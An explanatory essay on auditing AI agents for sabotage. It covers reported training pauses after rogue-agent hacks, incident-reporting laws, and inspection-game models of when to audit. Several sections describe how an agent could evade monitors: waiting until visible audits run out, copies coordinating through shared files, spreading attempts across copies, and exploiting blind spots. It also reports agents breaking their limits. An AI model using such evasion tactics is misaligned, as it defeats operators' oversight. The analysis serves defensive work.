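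Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for roughly a month, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026), which cites Reuters. It paused its own tests only briefly. It also paused riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks, and by August 31 it had restarted most of them but kept some paused until people could review them. OpenAI had also paused some of its training, according to Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

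Outside testers who use Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to commit to a set of practices. By default, they should run tests in an isolated environment without internet access and check the isolation before each test, which makes an attempt less likely to succeed. They should also confirm that the task has a permitted solution. This should lower the attempt rate, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way that isn't permitted. Anthropic also wants a monitor to end the exercise and alert a person if the agent leaves its permitted scope, so that someone can respond sooner.

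In November, Anthropic went further and delayed a model's release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to strengthen its protections against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be extended if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Delaying a model's release is much easier than withdrawing it later, because no customer depends on it yet and far fewer copies are running.

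### What developers have to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury resulting from a loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model's weights. Theft that hurts nobody is not enough by itself. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour. Only this last category could readily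 include an attempt that a monitor blocked.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

Neither deadline is short enough to contain an agent. At ten attempts a day and a 2% miss rate, an agent left running would have a 45% chance of at least one success in 72 hours and a 95% chance in 15 days. The reports can warn other developers and help the authorities respond, but the developer has to stop the agent long before either deadline. The laws also do not directly penalise slow detection, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

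European rules also have gaps. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives signatories five days to report serious security breaches and 15 to report serious harm. These reports go to the authorities, not the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that an incident involving OpenAI's agents on a German wiki did not fit either category cleanly. After confirming the incident, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such cases.

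OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, 2026, describes a voluntary framework for tracking, investigating and publicly disclosing cases of misalignment. The first six reports cover unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, write that OpenAI was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. Anthropic is setting up its own regular disclosure process, with criteria for what it will publish and when.

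A case can become public because of how the model behaved, even if nobody was hurt. A blocked sabotage attempt is what safety engineers call a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but didn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considered how near-miss reports and voluntary channels can work alongside mandatory reporting thresholds. A voluntary channel suits ambiguous cases, which a developer might otherwise argue fall below a legal threshold, but the developer can stop using it when the reports become embarrassing.

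Near-miss reports would be most useful to outsiders if they included how many episodes the monitor had read and how much time passed between the attempt, the catch and the response. Six incidents in a thousand episodes would be alarming, but six in a hundred million might only mean that the monitor misses a lot.

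## Inspection games in which the agent chooses when to try

So far we have assumed a fixed attempt rate, as if an agent attempted sabotage at random. But an agent that expects inspections might behave until the inspector is busy elsewhere. An inspection game models this situation mathematically. An inspector who can make only a few inspections faces a party that may gain by breaking rules, and each side plans for what the other might do. Researchers developed many of these games for arms control, and they usually assume a rule-breaker who knows what it wants and dislikes getting caught, which may not be true of an AI agent.

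### How likely a catch has to be

Suppose an agent has one chance to break a rule. It gains g if the inspector misses the attempt, loses L if the inspector catches it, and gets nothing if it behaves. If the chance of a catch is p, an attempt is worth (1 − p)g − pL on average. This is negative, so the agent does better by behaving, when

p > g / (g + L)

If the agent would gain as much from succeeding as it would lose from being caught, the inspector has to catch more than half of its attempts to deter it from trying. If the loss is nine times the gain, catching more than 10% is enough.

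This reasoning comes from the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. On this view, criminals differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose, not in their basic motivation. If offenders are indifferent to risk, an authority can spend less on police by halving the chance of conviction, and keep the number of offences the same by doubling the fine. But the American crime data it cites suggest that offenders usually respond more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of punishment, which in this model means that they like risk.

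A monitor that catches 98% of attempts would deter an agent unless the gain was more than 49 times the loss. But if the agent has found a blind spot, only the random audits can catch it. With the 4% chance of detection in the earlier example, the loss would have to be more than 24 times the gain to deter it. Deterrence depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to be caught, so a monitor it doesn't know about can't deter it, even though that monitor may catch it.

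### Why both sides randomise

Audits cost money, so the inspector also has to choose when to audit. Suppose an audit costs $20 and catching an attempt saves $2,000. If the inspector always audits, the agent makes no attempts and each audit wastes $20. If the inspector then stops auditing, the agent starts making attempts, and audits become worthwhile again. For any pair of fixed choices, one side would do better by switching.

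In the only stable outcome, called a Nash equilibrium, both sides randomise. The inspector audits with probability g/(g + L), so the agent neither gains nor loses on average by trying. The agent makes an attempt 1% of the time, so the expected benefit of an audit, 1% of $2,000, equals its $20 cost.

A heavier penalty saves the inspector money on audits but doesn't reduce attempts. If the agent's loss when caught rises from one to nine times its gain, the audit rate falls from 50% to 10%, but the agent still makes an attempt 1% of the time. To reduce attempts, the inspector has to commit to auditing more often than seems worthwhile once the agent is behaving.

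### Ten periods and two inspections

An agent with many opportunities also has to decide when to try. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studied an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extended the problem to a party that may break the rules several times.

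The game is zero-sum and has T periods. The inspector has M inspections, and the agent intends to make up to K attempts, at most one per period. In each period, the inspector decides whether to inspect and the agent decides whether to try, neither knowing the other's choice. If the agent tries in a period without an inspection, it gains 1, which it keeps even if it is caught later. If it tries in a period with an inspection, it is always caught, loses b, and the game ends. The agent sees every inspection, so it knows how many are left.

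Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, and the agent intends one attempt, which gains it 1 point if it succeeds and loses it 1 if it is caught. If the inspector inspects in the first period with probability p, an immediate attempt is worth (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. Waiting is worth p, because the agent can safely try in the second period only if the inspector has already used the inspection. The two are equal when p is one third, so the inspector inspects in the first period a third of the time and expects to lose a third of a point.

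For longer games, von Stengel solves the same problem period by period. The solution uses the sum

s(T, M) = C(T, 0)b^M + C(T, 1)b^(M − 1) + … + C(T, M)

in which C(T, i) is again the number of ways to choose i things out of T. The inspector should inspect in the first period with probability

s(T − 1, M − 1) / s(T, M)

and the inspector's expected loss is

[C(T, M + 1) − C(T − K, M + 1)] / s(T, M)

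With ten periods, two inspections and a penalty of 1, s(10, 2) is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 and s(9, 1) is 10. The probability of inspection in the first period is therefore 10/56, or about 18%, whatever K is. In the second period, it rises to 9/46, or about 20%, if the inspector didn't inspect in the first, and falls to 10% if the inspector did, because only one inspection remains.

| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 9 |
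|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection in the first period | 20% | 18% | 8% |
| Expected loss, one intended attempt | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Two intended attempts | 1.42 | 1.14 | 0.30 |
| Four | 2.22 | 1.79 | 0.46 |
| Eight | 2.67 | 2.14 | 0.56 |

Against the inspector's best schedule, the agent can do no better than to wait until both inspections have been used and then make an attempt in every remaining period. The expected loss is therefore the average number of periods left after the last inspection, counting at most K of them. With a penalty of 1, there is a 64% chance that at least one period is left.

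A heavier penalty lets the inspector save inspections for later periods. When b is 9, even a small chance of an inspection makes an early attempt not worth the risk, so the inspector can save both inspections, and the chance that a period is left over falls to 17%. With a single inspection, the inspector gives each of the first nine periods the same probability and the last period 1 + b times as much. When b is 9, the last period's probability is 10/19.

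If the agent couldn't see the inspections, it wouldn't be able to wait until they ran out. Two inspections placed at random among ten periods would give each attempt a 20% chance of being caught. With a penalty of 9, the deterrence threshold is 10%, so the agent would never try, and the loss would fall from 0.17 to zero. Operators of AI agents usually audit episodes after they end, so by default the agent can't see the inspections. Operators lose this advantage if agents can find out which episodes reviewers have read.

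The model also covers harm that needs several successes. Von Stengel lets each success have its own reward, and gives the example of repeated thefts of nuclear material, where the one that completes a bomb may be worth the most. If only the third success has value, the loss with a penalty of 1 falls from 0.64 to 21/56, or 0.38, which is the chance that at least three periods remain after the last inspection.

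### Why the inspector need not know how many attempts to expect

The number of intended attempts, K, appears in the formula for the loss but not in the formula for the inspection probability. This helps the inspector, who usually doesn't learn what happened in a skipped period and so can't know how many attempts the agent has left.

Dresher had solved two special cases. In one, the agent wants a single success. Once it has succeeded, nothing the inspector does matters, so the inspector can always act as if the attempt were still to come. In the other, the agent wants as many successes as possible, so it can benefit from every period without an inspection, and again the inspector doesn't need to know what happened earlier. Dresher worked out the value of both games but not the inspection probabilities. These are the same in both games, and von Stengel thinks Dresher would probably have noticed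 this if he had worked them out.

Von Stengel proved that they are the same for every K in between, but didn't find an intuitive reason. The result requires the penalty for each attempt to be proportional to what that attempt would have earned. Withdrawing an AI agent's access doesn't meet this condition, because the agent loses the same access whether it was spoiling an experiment or copying a model's weights. With that penalty, if the agent's attempts differ in value, the best schedule depends on how many have already succeeded, which the operator doesn't know.

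### What a public commitment adds

In the games so far, the inspector gains when the agent is penalized, which is odd because catching the agent also means that the inspections failed to prevent an attempt. In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler proposed a version in which both sides lose something when the agent is caught, though the inspector loses less than when an attempt goes undetected.

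Suppose the inspector loses 1 for a miss and 0.5 for a catch. With ten periods, two inspections and one intended attempt, the inspector's expected loss is 0.89 by von Stengel's formulas. It is the same whether the agent's penalty is 1 or 9, for the same reason that a heavier penalty didn't reduce attempts in the one-period game.

The inspector does better by announcing the inspection probabilities in advance and using a random device that the agent can check, such as a roulette wheel. Maschler found that the agent then behaves for as long as any inspections remain, because trying earlier would not raise its expected payoff. If the two options tie, the inspector can break the tie by making inspection very slightly more likely. The inspector's expected loss falls to 0.64 with a penalty of 1 and to 0.17 with a penalty of 9. The agent's expected payoff is unchanged, so the inspector's whole gain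 comes from avoiding attempts that end in a catch.

The announcement has to bind the inspector, because once the agent is behaving, every inspection looks like a waste, and an inspector who is free to skip it will be tempted to. An AI developer might make its commitment credible by letting an outside organisation draw the episodes to audit and publish how many audits took place.

Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) explain in *Inspection Games over Time* that commitment doesn't help the inspector when one side's loss is exactly the other's gain, because the inspector can already guarantee the best result even when announcing the plan. But commitment can help a great deal when inspections produce false alarms, because it may then be the only way to get the other side to comply.

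### Inspections that make mistakes

False alarms weaken deterrence, since a party that behaves may suffer anyway. Avenhaus and Okada compare what the inspected party expects from cheating with what it expects from compliance, including the cost of false alarms. If a false alarm has probability α and costs the agent F, the chance of a catch has to satisfy

p > (g + αF) / (g + L)

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the extra term hardly matters in a single episode, but it can matter over a long period. If an operator withdrew an agent at every unconfirmed flag, even an honest agent would lose access after about a thousand episodes on average, so the agent would have much less future access to lose by cheating.

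Avenhaus and Krieger give an example with one inspection over two periods, in which the violator loses 10 if caught and a false alarm means a loss of 3. If an undetected violation is worth 4 or 6, the inspector can choose a false-alarm rate that makes the other side comply. If it is worth 12, no false-alarm rate works. With a gain of 12 and a loss of 10, the deterrence condition requires a 55% chance of a catch, but a single inspection can't give both periods more than a 50% chance.

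Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, study harm that grows until someone discovers it, such as sewage flowing into a river. The inspector makes one unannounced inspection during a fixed interval, at whose end a perfect inspection finds any violation. The polluter can start at any moment and doesn't notice the inspection unless it raises an alarm. When both sides choose their timing as well as possible, the pollution lasts for this share of the interval on average:

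[α + (1 − β)(1 − α)^((1 − β + α)/α)] / (1 − β + α)

where α is the false-alarm rate and β the miss rate. For an inspection that makes no mistakes, the share approaches 1/e, or 37%, so over a year the pollution lasts about 4.4 months. With a miss rate of 2% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it lasts 4.5 months. An inspection that misses half of all violations allows about 7.3 months, compared with twelve if there were no inspection before the end of the year.

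The perfect inspector never inspects after about seven and a half months, because by then there is too little harm left to prevent. The polluter starts on the first day with probability 37% and otherwise picks a random later date. A false alarm helps the polluter by revealing that the inspector has used the only inspection, so the polluter can start immediately. An operator's reviewers could give away the same information if they questioned an agent about a harmless episode.

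### Several parties and their past records

Inspectors usually watch more than one party. *Optimal Dynamic Inspection* (Solan and Zhao, 2017) models two agents and an inspector who can check at most one of them per period. An agent gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses c, which is less than 1, if the inspector catches it. Solan and Zhao note that fines are often low in practice, for legal and ethical reasons and because courts sometimes convict innocent people.

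If c is 0.7, the inspector must check an agent with at least 59% probability to deter it. Deterring two agents would require probabilities that add up to 118%, which is impossible. If the agents care only about the present, the inspector can deter one but must let the other break the rules in every period. If they also care about the future, the inspector can use later inspections as a reward or punishment.

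In *Avoiding tax avoidance* (1984), Greenberg proposed dividing taxpayers into three groups. If an audit catches people in the first group cheating, they move to the second. Auditors rarely check the second group. When they do, anyone they find honest returns to the first group, and anyone they catch cheating moves to the third, where they audit everyone forever. The threat of permanent audits keeps people in the second group honest, and since almost everyone is in that group, there is very little cheating overall. Greenberg showed that an authority could make evasion as rare as it liked on any budget, but only if taxpayers are patient enough that even a tiny risk of permanent audits outweighs what they could gain by cheating this year.

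Solan and Zhao found a much better scheme for people who are only fairly patient. Both agents start with the same number of tokens. An agent gains tokens when an inspection finds that it has behaved, and loses tokens when the inspector checks the other agent instead. The inspector checks the agent with more tokens less often, because it has more to lose. If the inspector catches an agent breaking the rules, it inspects that agent in every later period. Once an agent runs out of tokens, the inspector permanently checks it just often enough to deter it. The other agent eventually enters a cycle in which it behaves for a fixed number of periods and may then break the rules once without being inspected.

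An agent deciding whether to cheat compares what happens if an inspector finds it cheating with what happens if the inspector finds it behaving. It receives the same amount either way when nobody checks, so rewarding it in that case would be a waste, even though taking tokens from an agent that did nothing wrong looks unfair.

Solan and Zhao weight each period's violations 10% less than the previous period's. With c at 0.7, the weighted total is 10 if the inspector lets one agent break the rules every time, about 7.5 with Greenberg's three groups, and 0.36 with the token scheme.

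Applying this to AI agents would be difficult. Both schemes use permission to break the rules as a reward, which no operator could offer where a single successful sabotage attempt can't be undone. Future rewards would also have little effect on a model whose developer replaces it within a few weeks. And the record would have to belong to the model version, because a copy that has behaved well is no more trustworthy than a new copy of the same version.

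### Whether an AI agent minds a catch

If an agent loses nothing when the monitor catches it, L = 0 and the deterrence threshold is 100%, so only certain detection would stop it. Von Stengel's model also allows b to be slightly negative, which would describe an agent that gains something from an attempt even when caught, and so can't be deterred even by certain detection.

Many attempts also involve no such calculation. An agent that misunderstands a restriction doesn't weigh the risk of breaking it, and one that wrongly believes it is in a simulation, as Claude Mythos 5 often did, might see the restriction but expect no consequences.

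Deterrence could still work on an agent that cares only about finishing its task. Suppose a forbidden shortcut always finishes the task unless the monitor catches it, and the operator ends the episode after a catch. The shortcut then succeeds with probability β, the monitor's miss rate. If the permitted route succeeds with probability h, the agent does better to follow the rules whenever h is greater than β. For example, if the miss rate is 2%, the agent does better on the permitted route even if that route succeeds only 3% of the time.

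This changes if the operator only blocks the shortcut and lets the agent continue. The agent can then try the shortcut first and still take the permitted route if that fails, so it loses almost nothing by being caught. Deterrence also fails if the task has no permitted solution, because h is then zero. This is another reason to confirm that a permitted solution exists before giving an agent a task.

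The deterrence condition also applies to training, where the agent doesn't need to calculate anything. If a successful cheat scores g, a caught one scores −L and honest work scores zero, training discourages cheating on average when p is greater than g/(g + L). Here the developer can set L as high as it likes. But the condition has to hold for each kind of cheating separately, so even a huge penalty can't discourage a kind that the monitor always misses.

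An operator could measure deterrence directly by giving an agent the same test tasks with and without a notice that reviewers audit a stated share of episodes. If the notice cut the attempt rate from 3% to 1.5%, the operator would need about 1,500 independent runs with the notice and 1,500 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The operator would also have to check that the agent hadn't switched to attempts that are harder to recognise, or taken the notice as a sign that it was in a test.

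### Whether copies share a purpose or a memory

In von Stengel's game, a single player plays all ten periods, remembers every inspection and suffers the penalty. By contrast, copies of an AI model work in separate episodes, and most never learn what happened in other episodes.

If each copy cares only about its own episode, an audit the next day can't deter it, because the episode will be over by then. Withdrawing the model would affect only copies that haven't started. The operator can penalize such a copy only while it is working, which is a reason to use monitors that act before the episode ends.

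If the copies share a purpose, deterrence could work well, because withdrawal would end every copy's chance to pursue that purpose. But the copies would also have a reason to plan together, perhaps by attempting nothing until one of them reached a valuable target, so they would be more dangerous if deterrence failed.

Copies need some shared memory to count inspections and wait for them to run out. They might share memory by writing to the same files or accounts, as the agents in AISI's July tests did. If the operator clears this storage between episodes, the copies can't time their attempts around inspections.

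Clearing storage doesn't stop every kind of coordination. If a million copies reason the same way and want about one attempt in total, each can make an attempt with a probability of one in a million. There is then a 37% chance of no attempt, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of more.

Inspectors of nuclear sites face a similar uncertainty when a state has several facilities. Avenhaus and Krieger note that the operators might act independently or might plan a single violation at one facility. For inspections at fixed dates, researchers had solved this problem only for two facilities and two inspections. Solan and Zhao's token scheme assumes that the two agents have separate interests. If they shared a purpose, one could accept permanent inspections while the other took advantage of the inspector's absence.

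### Choosing payoffs for an agent nobody understands

These calculations need numbers for what the agent gains and loses. Avenhaus and Krieger say inspectors can often estimate such payoffs only very roughly, or not at all, even for human organisations. Some IAEA officials hoped to avoid the problem by using one overall detection probability for states with different incentives. The statistician Carl Bennett objected that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

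Sometimes the inspector's best plan doesn't depend on the payoffs. Avenhaus and Krieger give an example in which the inspector makes one surprise visit at the end of the first, second or third quarter, and a final inspection at the end of the year finds any violation still undiscovered. The inspector should choose the three dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. A violator who starts at the best time then escapes discovery for 11/6 quarters on average, or five and a half months. A would-be violator complies if the penalty outweighs what it would gain in that time, but this schedule is the inspector's best whether or not it does.

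The cautious assumption about an AI agent is that it wants whatever harms the operator most and loses nothing but its access when caught. In von Stengel's game this means b = 0, and the best inspection schedule is then an ordinary random audit, in which every choice of two periods out of ten is equally likely. Under this schedule the agent gets at most 2.67 successes on average, however it times its attempts. This limit doesn't depend on the agent's actual goals or on whether it can see the inspections.

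An operator who wrongly assumes that being caught will hurt the agent can do much worse. Suppose the operator uses the schedule for b = 9, which saves inspections for later, but the agent doesn't mind being caught and tries in every period. The agent would succeed 5.4 times on average before the first inspection ended its access, twice as often as under random audits.

Pessimism also has a downside, but it is small if the agent can't see the audits. When being caught really is nine times as bad for the agent as a success is good, hidden random audits deter it completely. If the agent can watch the audits, it waits until they run out and gets 2.67 successes on average, compared with 0.56 under the schedule designed for it.

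These limits depend on ending the agent's access when it is first caught, not on deterring it. Avenhaus and Krieger describe a version by Minoru Sakaguchi in which the game continues after a catch. If there were also no other penalty for being caught, an agent that tried in all ten periods would succeed eight times. Ending access can therefore prevent most of the harm even from an agent that threats cannot influence.

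The objection to worst-case payoffs is that they assume an opponent much more capable and determined than the agents operators have seen. This agent knows the audit policy, always chooses the best moment and never makes an attempt by accident. An operator who prepares only for that agent may spend too little on clearer instructions and solvable tasks, which would prevent many of the attempts that do happen. The assumption can also make every safeguard short of certain detection look inadequate, including the random audits in the earlier example, which this agent has a 96% chance of getting past on any one attempt.

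The objection is strongest for harm that builds up slowly and that people can repair, because the operator can watch how often agents make attempts and adjust. It is much weaker for harm that takes only one successful attempt, because an operator who waits for evidence that agents can time their attempts carefully might get it from the one that succeeds.
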